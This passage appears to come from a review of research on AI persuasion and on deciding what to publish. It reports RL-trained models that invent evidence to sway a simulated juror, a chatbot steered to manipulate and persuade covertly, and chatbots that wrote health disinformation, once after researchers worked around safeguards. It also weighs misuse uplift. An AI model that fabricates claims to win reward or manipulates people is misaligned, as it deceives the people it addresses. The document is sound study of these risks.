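A selector can only pick from what a model already writes, while reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the model towards whatever scores well. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, trained small models this way on criminal trials from London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each model played the prosecutor and was supposed to use only a fixed list of evidence. A larger model played a juror and reported the probability that it would convict. The prosecutor's reward was almost entirely the rise in that probability.

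With a juror who started at a probability of 0.1, the two main models initially raised that probability by 0.49 and 0.37. After 100 training steps, both raised it by 0.86, but invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also became worse at recognising their own inventions when the researchers asked whether the claims were true, so not all of the false claims were deliberate deception. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining guidance on acceptable arguments, a few clean examples and penalties for misconduct.

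People might not respond as the simulated juror did. Invented claims were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but people in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were not significantly more persuaded when a model was told to make up facts. Training a model against a simulated listener may therefore make it more dishonest without making it better at persuading people.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that a model with 3 billion parameters, trained to persuade a single simulated listener, also became better at persuading two others. This is some evidence that such training teaches a model more than how to exploit one listener. But all three listeners were language models, which can share the same errors about what persuades people.

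### Refining messages for a simulated audience

*A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used a simulated audience to improve replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. One model wrote a reply, models playing pro-Russian readers scored and criticised it, and another model revised the first model's instructions before the next attempt. The researchers acknowledge that the same design could in principle improve harmful messages.

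The researchers checked the simulated audience against people twice. In the first check, two human evaluators compared 360 pairs of replies. Their choices matched the simulated scores for persuasiveness only when the two scores were far apart, and there was little or no match for emotional engagement and shareability. The evaluators also complained of bad grammar, muddled metaphors and misused emojis, so the researchers added instructions to write naturally.

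The same two people then compared replies from before and after refinement. They preferred the refined version about 82% of the time for persuasiveness, 81% for emotional engagement and 84% for shareability. But the refined versions also used new writing instructions based on human feedback, so the preference may be due as much to better grammar as to the simulated audience.

Neither check measured a change of opinion, and the evaluators were political science students, not the pro-Russian readers the models imitated. In a final test, simulated readers rated the persuasiveness of the pro-Russian claims at 91 out of 100 when the claims appeared alone, 57 when they appeared with an ordinary AI reply, and 50 when they appeared with a refined one. A different model played these readers, but they had the same personas as the audience that guided the refinement. It is unknown how well the loop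 would work on real supporters of Russia.

### Google DeepMind's test of manipulation

Google DeepMind built a framework to measure manipulation, not to train a more persuasive model. King (2026) announced the framework in March in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, along with the results of the nine experiments by Akbulut and colleagues on public policy, finance and health.

The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. In the steered group, Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt. In the unsteered group, it had the same kind of goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent facts. People in both groups exchanged at least five messages with the model. The comparison group read cards that favoured one side, so the study measures the AI's effect relative to that of one-sided reading material.

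Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. They could then act on it, first at no cost and then with bonus money from the study. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate to a campaign group. In the finance studies they could stake the bonus on an investment plan, and in the health studies they could give up some of it for a trial of a food supplement. Participants learned afterwards that the petitions were mock-ups and that the campaign groups and supplements were fictional.

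The table shows odds ratios for the AI compared with the cards. A ratio above 1 means the outcome was more common with the AI, and brackets mark results whose 95% interval includes 1.

| Outcome | Policy, steered | Policy, unsteered | Finance, steered | Finance, unsteered | Health, steered | Health, unsteered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| View became much stronger | 1.46 | 1.39 | 4.76 | 3.53 | (1.04) | 0.73 |
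| View switched sides | 2.10 | 1.83 | 3.44 | 3.05 | 1.42 | (0.79) |
| Action without cost | 1.34 | 1.25 | (1.20) | (1.16) | (1.07) | (1.05) |
| Action with money | (1.25) | (1.25) | 1.52 | 1.38 | (1.16) | (1.02) |

In finance, the steered AI tried to win over 502 people, and 327 of them (65%) switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read opposing cards. This is the ratio of 3.44 in the table. The effects on beliefs were largest in finance and smallest in health, where King also describes the AI as least effective.

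The cards explain part of this ranking. The health cards were reviews from other users, and among people whose view could still be strengthened, 58% moved at least halfway towards full agreement. For the finance cards, the figure was 17%. With the steered AI it was 59% in health and 49% in finance, so by this measure the AI's absolute effect was no smaller in health. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that the strength of the cards may have affected the comparison. Participants also found the AI less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of its safety training.

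The researchers counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations. The tactics appeared in 30.3% of the steered AI's replies and 8.8% of the unsteered AI's, but none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two groups. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while attacks on other groups and attempts to make people distrust their sources were associated with more. These are correlations, and the AI may have used some tactics mainly on people who were already resisting.

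The language model that did the counting was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a harder set, where human judges also disagreed. Using it to pick the messages with the most fear and guilt might even yield less persuasive ones. But a manipulator could instead discard any draft the model flags and send a persuasive one that it misses.

Success also differed significantly between participants in India and those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A scorer that works well in one country could have a much lower r in another.

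### Which parts of an evaluation framework help a misuser most

An evaluation framework consists of the prompts, tasks, code and study procedures that researchers use to measure persuasion. The table ranks these parts, along with the data and scorers a study can produce, by how directly someone could use each to make messages more persuasive.

| Part | What a misuser could do with it | What they would still need |
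|---|---|---|
| Trained scorer | Pick the best of many drafts immediately | A model to write the drafts |
| Conversation data with opinions before and after | Train a scorer | Computing power and some skill |
| Scoring code | Rate drafts with an AI judge, or copy a training method | A judge that predicts human responses, or data to train one |
| Study protocol | Run a sound experiment on their own drafts | Participants and the money to pay them |
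| Survey items | Record people's opinions in that experiment | An experiment and messages to test |

The risk of misuse rises most when researchers release their data as well as their scoring code. Code that asks an ordinary model to rate messages is limited by that model, whose ratings correlate only weakly with actual persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues used data on real changes of opinion to build a scorer that worked. Conversations without the opinion ratings would be much less useful, because they don't show which arguments succeeded.

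Someone can use a protocol to build a better scorer than any AI judge, but only after paying thousands of participants. Survey items add the least, because several of those Akbulut and colleagues used, such as the ones on attitudes to AI and financial risk, come from questionnaires that other researchers had already published.

Which release would help most to increase persuasion can depend on what it contains. Code that trains a reward model is far more useful to someone who already has suitable data, and a scorer trained on too few conversations may be less useful than a good protocol. Even a strong scorer can go out of date, as the campaign theories that worked in 2018 did by 2020, and its owner would have to test it on people again to find out whether it still works.

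## Which parts of a targeting system researchers publish and which they withhold

Researchers who study AI persuasion often publish their prompts and analysis code but withhold raw conversations and finished tools. The withheld parts are not always the ones that would help a misuser most. Anyone could rebuild some of them for a few dollars, and the part that would cost the most to replace is kept private to protect participants.

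### Five release decisions

Islam released the prompt templates, evaluation code and aggregate statistics from the audit of climate messages, but did not release a system for automated microtargeting, to limit misuse. Kronfeld and colleagues used a simulated audience to refine replies to pro-Russian claims. They published code, data and their initial prompts, but withheld the refined prompts, the full list of rhetorical techniques, and the profiles of the 18 real X users their models imitated.

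Google DeepMind has published the materials from its manipulation study. King announced that they include everything needed to run the same experiments on people, and hoped that publishing them would help protect the public and advance the field. If they are complete, they include the instructions for Gemini to use manipulative tactics.

For *Political Persuasion and Endorsement in Large Language Models* (2026), Antelmi, Galdeman and colleagues had six small open models rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to endorse 7,730 tweets about the war in Ukraine and 3,532 passages from news articles. Half of the texts used a persuasion technique such as name-calling or an appeal to fear. When the models played a typical social media user, they gave the tweets with such techniques an average of 2.1 and the other tweets 2.9. When they played a right-leaning user, both averages were 3.4. The researchers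 acknowledge that a manipulator could exploit such patterns. They reported only aggregate results and promised to share their code once the paper was accepted.

Hackenburg and colleagues published their analysis code, aggregated data and the full text of the instructions they gave their models, including one to make up evidence. They kept the raw conversations private to protect participants.

In the table, "not mentioned" means that the public statement about the release leaves that part out.

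| Part | Islam | Kronfeld and colleagues | King | Antelmi and colleagues | Hackenburg and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | Published | Starting prompts published | Covered by study materials | Published | Published |
| Evaluation code | Published | Published | Not mentioned | Promised on acceptance | Published |
| Generated messages | Examples only | At least examples | Not mentioned | None written | Raw conversations withheld |
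| Optimised prompts | None made | Withheld | Not mentioned | None made | Most persuasive instruction published |
| Participant data | No participants | Profiles of imitated users withheld | Not mentioned | No participants | Aggregated only |
| Trained models | None trained | None trained | Not mentioned | None trained | Not mentioned |
| Working system | Not released | Released in part | Not mentioned | None built | Not mentioned |

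Some persuasion studies release more. The repository for *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* contains the raw experiment data, the messages that GPT-4 and human experts wrote, and the analysis code. Kobi Hackenburg is one of its two contacts, so the same researcher has made different choices in different studies, probably because the later study recorded conversations. People who type to a chatbot for nine minutes may mention their job, town or an illness, which makes the raw text much harder to publish safely than ratings.

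### What outsiders can actually get

A release statement can mislead readers about what other people can do. Hackenburg and colleagues' preprint describes all code and replication materials as public. Readers can use them to check the published results, but they can't retrain the reward model, because that requires the private conversations. The researchers couldn't post the reward model online either, because it is a trained version of GPT-4o, which OpenAI lets customers use but not download.

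Kronfeld and colleagues withheld less than their statement suggests. Their appendix contains the prompts for every role in the system, from the model that writes replies to the one that revises its instructions, and outlines the whole procedure in pseudo-code. They list all ten writing styles they tested and name the most effective technique for each goal. Repetition worked best for persuasiveness, fear-mongering for emotional engagement, and card stacking (presenting only the facts that favour one side) for getting people to share a message. They also cite the earlier research that their list of techniques follows, so a determined reader could recover much of it.

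Each withheld user profile contained a summary of one person's posting history and ten of that person's tweets, which a model used to imitate that person as a simulated reader. To test the imitation, the researchers showed each model ten new tweets, five by the person it was imitating and five by other pro-Russian users, and asked which ones it had written. The models were right 86% of the time. Withholding the profiles protects those 18 people, but anyone could use the published template to imitate somebody else.

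Antelmi and colleagues report only aggregates, which keeps inflammatory tweets out of the paper but does little to stop a manipulator. The texts come from existing datasets, the models are free to download, and the paper contains the exact prompt. Rating 11,262 texts with six models in three roles takes 202,716 single-digit answers, and the models are small enough to run on one good graphics card. The paper also includes the averages for each topic and technique, which would be the most useful results for a manipulator.

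### The case for publishing

Outsiders can find mistakes only if they can see how a study reached its results. Islam illustrates the odds ratio with an invented example, in which the adjective "driven" appears 25 times among 500 adjectives in messages to men and 10 times among 600 in messages to women. Islam gives the ratio as about 2.47, but the formula gives 2.93. A reader who sees this error would want to know whether the study's real ratios are correct, and can use the evaluation code to check.

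Readers can't check every result with the code alone. Islam's software counts "can" as a hedge even when the word expresses confidence. To find out how much this affected the results, a reader would need to rescore the original 1,320 messages. New messages from the same templates would differ, because models vary their answers and a company may have withdrawn the model. Publishing the messages would have made the audit easier to check, and 50-word texts about solar panels and heating bills would have given a propagandist very little help.

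Publishing the exact prompts also matters. Antelmi and colleagues found that rewording the prompt changed some of the ratings, although the main patterns remained. If researchers only describe their prompts, someone who gets a different result can't tell whether the original finding was wrong or the new wording caused the difference.

Regulators and journalists can also use published frameworks to run their own audits. Islam's full set of messages is about 66,000 words, which a commercial model can write for a few dollars. A regulator could test a new model with the same templates every few months instead of relying on the developer's own tests.

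When researchers withhold a cheap substitute for message testing, rich campaigns keep their advantage over small charities and rural clinics. But releasing it could also help small groups that want to spread false claims, because they are short of money too.

### The case for withholding

Kronfeld and colleagues judge that the risk from their framework lies "more in convenience than in new capability". They describe the framework as a cheaper substitute for testing messages on an audience, and argue that convenience matters most when a tool is ready to run. A reader who has only a description must write the program, find a model, build the simulated readers and fix whatever breaks. Many people tempted to run a smear campaign would give up along the way.

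Suppose 1,000 people are tempted to misuse a targeting tool, of whom 20 could build one from a description and 300 could use a finished one. Releasing the finished tool would let up to 280 more people run a campaign, even though it does nothing the first 20 couldn't already do. A researcher who considers only what the most skilled misuser could do would miss this increase.

Publication is also hard to reverse, because a team can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. When the risk is unclear, this is a good reason to hesitate, since the team can still publish later. But delay can do permanent harm too. If a health agency sends weaker vaccine reminders to women this autumn and nobody can detect the bias, an audit tool released next year will come too late for the patients who missed their vaccine.

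Several releases that are harmless separately may also be more useful in combination. Islam's templates vary a message by age, gender and region. Kronfeld and colleagues' prompts revise a message for a simulated audience. Hackenburg and colleagues explain how to train a reward model to pick the best of 12 or 20 possible replies. Someone could combine these into much of the writing and revision stages of a targeting pipeline, yet each team could truthfully say its own contribution was small. But this argument applies to almost any publication about persuasion, so a team can't use it to decide which part to withhold.

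### What the withheld parts would have added

Marginal uplift is what a release would let a misuser do beyond what they could do without it. One way to estimate it is by what the misuser would have to spend to replace the part that researchers withhold.

A competent person could write templates like Islam's in an hour. Turning them into a system that writes messages for every group takes only a short script that fills in each group's details, sends the prompt to a model and saves the answer. A coding assistant could write that script in minutes.

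If Islam had released a message-writing system, it would have saved a misuser perhaps an afternoon of work. Contact data or access to a delivery service would have helped a misuser more, but a research audit has no reason to contain either. Withholding the system was reasonable, but it probably prevented very little misuse.

Replacing Kronfeld and colleagues' refined prompts would take longer but cost little. In each round of refinement, one model writes a reply, 18 simulated readers score it, another model summarises their comments and a fourth revises the instructions, making 21 calls to a model. Every five rounds, the system also condenses the memory of each simulated reader, which adds 90 calls over the maximum of 25 rounds. One refined prompt therefore takes at most:

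25 × 21 + 90 = 615 calls

At an assumed half a cent per call, refining one prompt costs about $3, and refining all 60 costs $185. A propagandist would probably have to run the procedure even if the withheld prompts were published, because those prompts argue for Ukraine against particular Russian claims.

Kronfeld and colleagues withheld their prompts but published their refinement procedure, which would probably save a misuser more because it replaces human scores with simulated ones. If 18 people scored 25 replies at $1 per score, the scores for one prompt would cost $450, compared with a few dollars for simulated scores. The saving is worth less than it appears, because the simulated scores often failed to match human preferences.

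Of all the withheld parts in the table, Hackenburg and colleagues' private conversations, together with the opinion ratings, would probably have helped a misuser the most. The researchers trained their reward model on 56,283 of these conversations. Collecting that many again would cost about $113,000, assuming $2 per participant. A government or a national party could afford that, but most small groups could not.

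The conversations were withheld to protect participants' privacy, but that reason could cease to apply. Software might remove names and other identifying details well enough to satisfy an ethics board, or participants in a future study might agree to publication. The conversations would still be just as useful for training a persuasive model, so a team planning to release them needs to assess the risk of misuse separately from privacy.

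Researchers who estimate marginal uplift may underestimate how hard a task is for a beginner, since work that takes a programmer an hour can take a newcomer a week. Their estimates also go out of date as models improve and other people publish. If every team points to what is already public, each can justify releasing slightly more than the last.

### Staged release

A team can release a tool in stages and watch for misuse after each one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. In February it published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, because it feared people would use the model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. By then it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

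The delay gave researchers time to study how convincing the text was and how well software could detect it. But a staged release delays access only until somebody else builds the same model, so OpenAI did not fully control the timing. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own version of the full-size model and estimated that the computing cost about $50,000.

Staged release also depends on researchers being able to see misuse. They can look for machine-written articles on public websites, but they can't see private text messages or chatbot conversations. A team that released a message optimiser in stages might find no evidence of harm because the harmful messages went to people's phones.

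Researchers can also release findings in stages. In 2025, Google DeepMind published some results on manipulation in safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro. Akbulut and colleagues later reported how often the model used manipulative tactics and gave detailed results for three subject areas and three countries. Early findings can alert other developers to a problem before anyone publishes a tool, but outsiders can't check the findings until researchers publish the methods too.

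### Structured access

Structured access means giving approved users limited use of a system or dataset instead of publishing it. A university could keep a persuasion scorer on its own server, for example, and let approved auditors submit messages and receive scores. It could record every request and withdraw access from anyone who misused the scorer.

Such controls do not necessarily prevent harmful uses. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model for research through OpenAI's ordinary commercial service, and a propagandist could do the same if the provider doesn't check what its customers are training. Even a provider that checks would have trouble telling researchers from propagandists, because their datasets of persuasive conversations look much the same.

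Users can also copy a scorer without downloading it. If each user may score 100 messages a day, one user can collect 36,500 scores in a year and train another model to predict those scores. A lower limit slows copying but may be too low for a serious audit.

Somebody also has to decide who is approved. A well-known university will probably get access more easily than a local charity or a journalist in a poor country, although the charity or journalist may need it more. The server costs money to run, so access may end when a research grant does.

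### Aggregate data and licences

Publishing only averages and totals protects participants better than publishing individual records, but not perfectly. Suppose a clinic reports that 20 patients rated their trust in vaccines at an average of 61 out of 100. One patient then withdraws from the study, and the clinic publishes a corrected average of 60 for the other 19. Anyone who knows who withdrew can calculate that person's answer:

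20 × 61 − 19 × 60 = 80

The clinic can reduce this risk by leaving out small groups and not publishing overlapping tables. But small groups, such as speakers of a minority language, are often the ones auditors most need to examine. With only aggregates, readers also can't try another analysis or identify any messages a researcher misclassified.

A licence lets people download a tool but limits how they may use it. Meta's terms for its Llama models, for instance, forbid using them to create disinformation. Such terms give the owner grounds to sue and can deter a company with lawyers and a reputation to protect. They do little to stop an anonymous group or a foreign government, because the downloaded model works the same way whether or not its user obeys the terms.

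Badly worded licence conditions can exclude the wrong people. A ban on all political persuasion may stop an election office from using the tool to encourage people to register, while a dishonest campaign ignores the ban. A better licence would name the forbidden acts, such as impersonating a doctor or lying about the date of an election.

### A release decision for an audit of vaccine messages

Suppose a university team and a regional health agency test whether a language model writes weaker flu reminders for some groups than for others. They generate 2,000 reminders, send some of them to 20,000 patients, and count vaccinations six weeks later. They also test whether the model refuses to write false claims about vaccines, and it writes 200. They now have eight things they could release.

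| Part | Who would benefit | What a misuser would gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt templates | Auditors testing other models | An hour's work | Publish |
| Scoring code | Readers checking the results | Very little, since it measures directness, not persuasion | Publish |
| 2,000 reminders | Researchers trying other measures | Very little | Publish after staff have read them |
| 200 false claims | Researchers studying refusals | Ready-made disinformation | Publish totals and share the texts with approved researchers |
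| Optimised prompt | Other clinics | A few dollars' worth of testing | Publish |
| Patient records | Researchers checking the pilot | Private medical information | Publish totals for large groups and allow approved analysis on the agency's computers |
| Trained scorer | Other health agencies | Possibly a way to find discouraging messages | Depends on its accuracy |
| Working system | Agencies that want to copy it | A link between patient records and a texting service | Withhold the system and publish its design |

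Staff need to read the reminders because automatic checks miss some problems. Kronfeld and colleagues used software to score the toxicity, from 0 to 1, of 180 refined replies and 360 replies written by trained staff at non-governmental organisations. The refined replies averaged 0.061, and the two staff-written sets averaged 0.076 and 0.062. Neither the software nor the researchers checked whether each reply was true, so a polite reminder with the wrong advice about allergies would pass the same test.

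The optimised prompt does not need the same caution that Kronfeld and colleagues showed with theirs, because the benefit of publishing it outweighs the small effort it would save a misuser. It tells the model to recommend the vaccine directly, explain how to book and include the same safety information for everyone. Other clinics could use it immediately. Somebody who wanted to discourage vaccination would have to replace nearly all of it.

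The trained scorer is the hardest part to decide whether to release. It predicts how many patients a reminder will bring in, so someone could misuse it to search for the messages with the lowest scores. An outsider couldn't easily rebuild it, even with plenty of money, because that would require matching messages to vaccination records. But if the scorer predicts poorly, using it to choose drafts would barely change how many patients come, however hard it is to rebuild.

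The team should therefore test the scorer on new messages before deciding, and set the threshold in advance so nobody is tempted to move it later. If the scorer is weak, the team can publish it for other researchers to study, as long as nobody could extract patients' details from it. If it is strong, the agency can run it on its own server and let other health agencies submit drafts. The agency should reserve some free places for small clinics. It should return only the name of the best draft, not the scores, so that the scorer is harder to copy and users can't ask for the worst message.

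The working system needs protection mainly because it connects to patient records. Companies already sell software for sending personalised texts, so withholding the program would hardly hinder a propagandist. Other agencies could follow the published design using their own records and security, and have a nurse check each message before sending it.

The team should also set a date, perhaps a year later, to review the restrictions. If someone else has published an equally accurate scorer by then, keeping this one on a private server would mainly inconvenience the clinics that had been following the rules.

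## How persuasion risks have been disclosed to developers, participants and the public

Researchers who find that a chatbot writes false health claims, or changes people's minds without their noticing, have to decide whom to tell and when. Computer security has an established procedure for this, responsible disclosure. It suits persuasion risks that a developer can fix, but not those that come from a model's general ability to argue. Disclosure has often gone badly. Developers have ignored reports, Reddit users learned of an experiment on them only after it had ended, and companies describe influence operations without measuring whether anyone changed their mind.

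### How security researchers disclose a flaw

Suppose a researcher finds that anyone can read the flu clinic's patient records by changing a number in a web address. She privately tells the company that makes the booking software and gives it a deadline, often about 90 days, to fix the flaw. The company fixes it and sends every clinic an update. She then publishes the details so that clinics know why they need the update and other programmers can avoid the mistake. If the company does nothing, she may publish once the deadline passes, which gives the company a reason to act.

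This order makes sense when there is a specific fault, a company able to fix it, and a good chance that attackers haven't found it yet. If no fix is coming, withholding the details for 90 days only leaves patients exposed for longer.

### Where the procedure fits persuasion

In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a flaw in an AI system as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A chatbot that writes vaccine disinformation against its developer's rules has a flaw in this sense, and the developer can retrain it or add a filter. Some flaws may be even easier to fix. Velez and colleagues recount that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. If a hidden instruction causes such behaviour, the developer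 can delete it.

Developers cannot repair persuasiveness in the same way. Models persuade partly by presenting many relevant facts, and a clinic's chatbot needs the same ability to answer questions about vaccines. Making a model worse at arguing would also make the chatbot less useful.

An explanation of the risk may be a voter's main protection, whereas a clinic with faulty software needs the update more than an explanation of the fault. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, a few sentences of warning made people noticeably harder to persuade. Voters therefore go without a warning while a researcher negotiates privately with a developer. The researcher can often avoid this by announcing the general finding early and withholding only the details that would help someone misuse it.

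If a researcher finds that a chatbot is steering users towards its owner's politics, reporting it privately gives the owner time to hide the evidence. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear in a chatbot's answers, so outsiders could detect it by asking the same questions repeatedly and looking for more politicised answers. Researchers should save dated copies of the answers before contacting the company.

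| Finding | Who could repair it | Who should hear first |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot writes false vaccine claims | Its developer | The developer, with a deadline |
| A model people have already downloaded does so | Its developer, but only in later versions | The developer and health agencies |
| A company secretly steers its users | The company, if it wants to | A regulator, with saved evidence |
| Models in general have become more persuasive | Nobody | The public |

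### Telling developers about health disinformation

In *Current safeguards, risk mitigation, and transparency measures of large language models*, Menz, Kuderer and colleagues (2024) nearly followed the security procedure. In September 2023 they asked five chatbots for blog posts claiming that sunscreen causes skin cancer or that an alkaline diet cures cancer, in versions for young adults, parents, older people and people with a recent cancer diagnosis. Three chatbots wrote 113 of the 120 posts requested, and the other two refused every time.

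The researchers then sent developers a standard message describing the requests and results, using the contact routes on the developers' websites. They asked each company to confirm receipt and to say whether it kept a public register of reported problems, offered a tool for detecting its model's text, or had published its intended safeguards. They sent a reminder after seven days and recorded replies for four weeks.

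The developers of the three chatbots that had written disinformation never confirmed that they had received the researchers' report. Anthropic, whose model had refused every request for disinformation, confirmed receipt, as did Poe, the service through which the researchers had used that model. Both also confirmed that they had no public register, detection tool or published guidelines on safeguards.

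Twelve weeks after the first tests, the researchers tried again with five requests per topic.

| Chatbot | September 2023 | December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Wrote 40 of 40 posts | Wrote posts only when the researchers worked around its safeguards |
| Bard (Google) | Wrote 37 of 40 | Still wrote them, with a new model |
| HuggingChat (Meta's Llama 2) | Wrote 36 of 40 | Still wrote them |
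| Copilot (Microsoft) | Refused all | Wrote them on request |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic, through Poe) | Refused all | Refused all |

ChatGPT had become stricter, but OpenAI didn't reply, so it's impossible to tell whether the report contributed. Copilot had become worse, so a developer that passes a test may fail it three months later. A company can act on a report without answering it, so the silence doesn't prove that nobody read the messages. But a researcher who hears nothing can't tell whether to wait for a fix or warn the public.

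Menz and colleagues published in March 2024, about six months after their first tests, which gave the developers more time than security researchers usually allow. The team offered the full set of generated texts only to qualified researchers and policymakers who explained why they wanted them. In an editorial summarised by BMJ Group, Kacper Gradon of Warsaw University of Technology argued that developers should be accountable for underestimating how people could misuse their products. Modi and colleagues' tests of newer chatbots in November 2025 showed that the problem continued after the publicity.

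### Where to send a report in 2026

Researchers now have more places to send a report, though many don't know about them. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems. These included four run by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, others run by security bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and public databases such as the AI Incident Database. Nine of the systems allow public disclosure, eight coordinate with other organisations, and only three let the reporter stay anonymous. The forms range from seven to 53 fields. Only CERT's and Google's include a question about whether the reporter has gone public or is about to. Developers need this information to judge how urgent a repair is.

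These channels are poorly suited to findings about persuasion. Three of the four developer channels in the comparison cover vulnerabilities, a term that mostly refers to security weaknesses. Google directs reports of harmful content elsewhere. OpenAI's form for reporting content covers safety incidents, but according to the comparison it doesn't offer public disclosure or coordination with other organisations. The public databases accept reports of hazards in any company's system, but the people who run them can't fix a model.

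Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the same flaw could affect both, so a team that repeated Menz and colleagues' study would still have to contact each developer separately. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres to share these reports. Meta, for example, could subscribe to all reports tagged with the name of one of its models, and a government agency could subscribe to all reports tagged with a type of harm.

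Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a system for reporting flaws in AI. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material, which may be illegal even to possess as evidence. They then fill in as few as six fields and can download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, agencies and databases at once. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, because a collection of unrepaired flaws would attract attackers.

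Longpre and colleagues have tried out early versions of a shared form for reporting flaws with security researchers, but have not yet measured whether developers repair flaws faster. The form solves the problem of finding the right address, but most developers didn't answer Menz and colleagues, who had already found the addresses.

### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Participants in a persuasion study also have a claim to know what researchers did to them. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments under 1,061 posts on the Reddit debating forum ChangeMyView without telling the users or the volunteer moderators. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the accounts' false identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black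 man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The forum bans AI-generated comments. The researchers admitted breaking this rule and apologised, but said the subject was important enough to justify it and that the study would not have been feasible if they had disclosed the AI use. They also said they had checked each comment for harm before posting it.

Users found out in late April 2025, when the moderators announced the experiment. The moderators filed a complaint with the university about the deception and the lack of consent, and asked it to block publication. According to The Decoder, they also objected that the team had begun personalising comments without a further ethics review. The personalisation reportedly used only broad demographic traits. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".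 Another researcher warned that the study had damaged the forum because users could no longer trust that they were debating people.

The university formally warned the lead researcher but at first defended the study, saying that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to their importance. 404 Media reported that the university's ethics committee had told the researchers beforehand that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and had recommended changes. The committee's advice was not legally binding, and Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed it. The committee has since said it will review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before an experiment begins.

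Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers then apologised for the distress, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. But they had already shared a preliminary write-up, and when they closed public access to it, Retraction Watch linked to a copy it had downloaded. The findings are therefore still public, but reviewers can't check them against the data.

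The case for withdrawing the results is that publication would have rewarded the researchers for breaking the forum's rules and might have encouraged others to do the same. The case against is that withdrawal did not undo the deception, and it left the public without a properly reviewed account of how well AI persuades people who don't know they are talking to it.

The moderators said they were happy to help researchers who approached them first. They contrasted the experiment with OpenAI's persuasion tests, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and so involved no unwitting participants. But a copy can't show whether a new comment would change a real person's mind. Researchers need live participants for that, and it is hard to get their consent without revealing what the experiment is testing.

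### Consent beforehand and debriefing afterwards

Researchers can ask people to join a study that may include persuasion, without saying when or about what. Velez and colleagues did this in their eight-week test of a covertly persuasive chatbot. Their consent form covered the study's length, payments and tasks, and the possibility that participants would see persuasive information. Review offices at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt from full ethical review. An automatic system alerted the researchers to sensitive or unsafe conversations so that they could step in.

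General consent of this kind respects people more than no consent, but participants still don't know what was done to them unless researchers tell them afterwards, in a debriefing. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed participants after their manipulation experiments. Velez and colleagues' ethics statement describes consent and safety monitoring but no debriefing.

Their earlier test on social media shows what a debriefing could correct. In the version that favoured social media, the chatbot had hidden instructions not to bring up harms to mental health unprompted, and to drop the argument and direct people to help if they showed signs of distress. Eight weeks after the first survey, agreement that scientists consider social media harmful was still about 0.1 standard deviations lower among people who had used this version than among those who had heard both sides. A week later, the difference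 was no longer statistically significant.

An immediate debriefing might have corrected that impression, but it would also have revealed, just before the main experiment, that the chatbot could carry hidden instructions. Velez and colleagues had a similar reason to wait after the main experiment, because they planned another survey four weeks later. They cancelled that survey because the first effect was so small. After that, a debriefing could no longer have spoiled their results.

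Revealing that the speaker was an AI did almost nothing to reduce persuasion in Chen and colleagues' experiment, so a debriefing that only tells participants they were talking to a chatbot is probably not enough. A study that shows parents a false claim about a vaccine should name the claim and explain why it is wrong.

### What companies report about influence operations

AI companies can see how propagandists and fraudsters use their models, which outside researchers can't. OpenAI has published reports on this since 2024. The closest thing to a full targeting pipeline in its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) is a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia. The scammers bought social media adverts aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which asked each man what kind of woman and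 relationship he wanted. It then passed him on to scammers who used ChatGPT to write and translate their messages. The operation's daily reports estimated how much money the scammers could take from each victim.

The same publication reports that some AI-written posts in a pro-Russian operation got tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the popularity of the account affected views more than the use of AI did, which fits the evidence that reach varies far more than persuasiveness.

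OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the institute's website. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the site and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute rejected the claim that it was not a legitimate think tank.

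### What the company reports leave out

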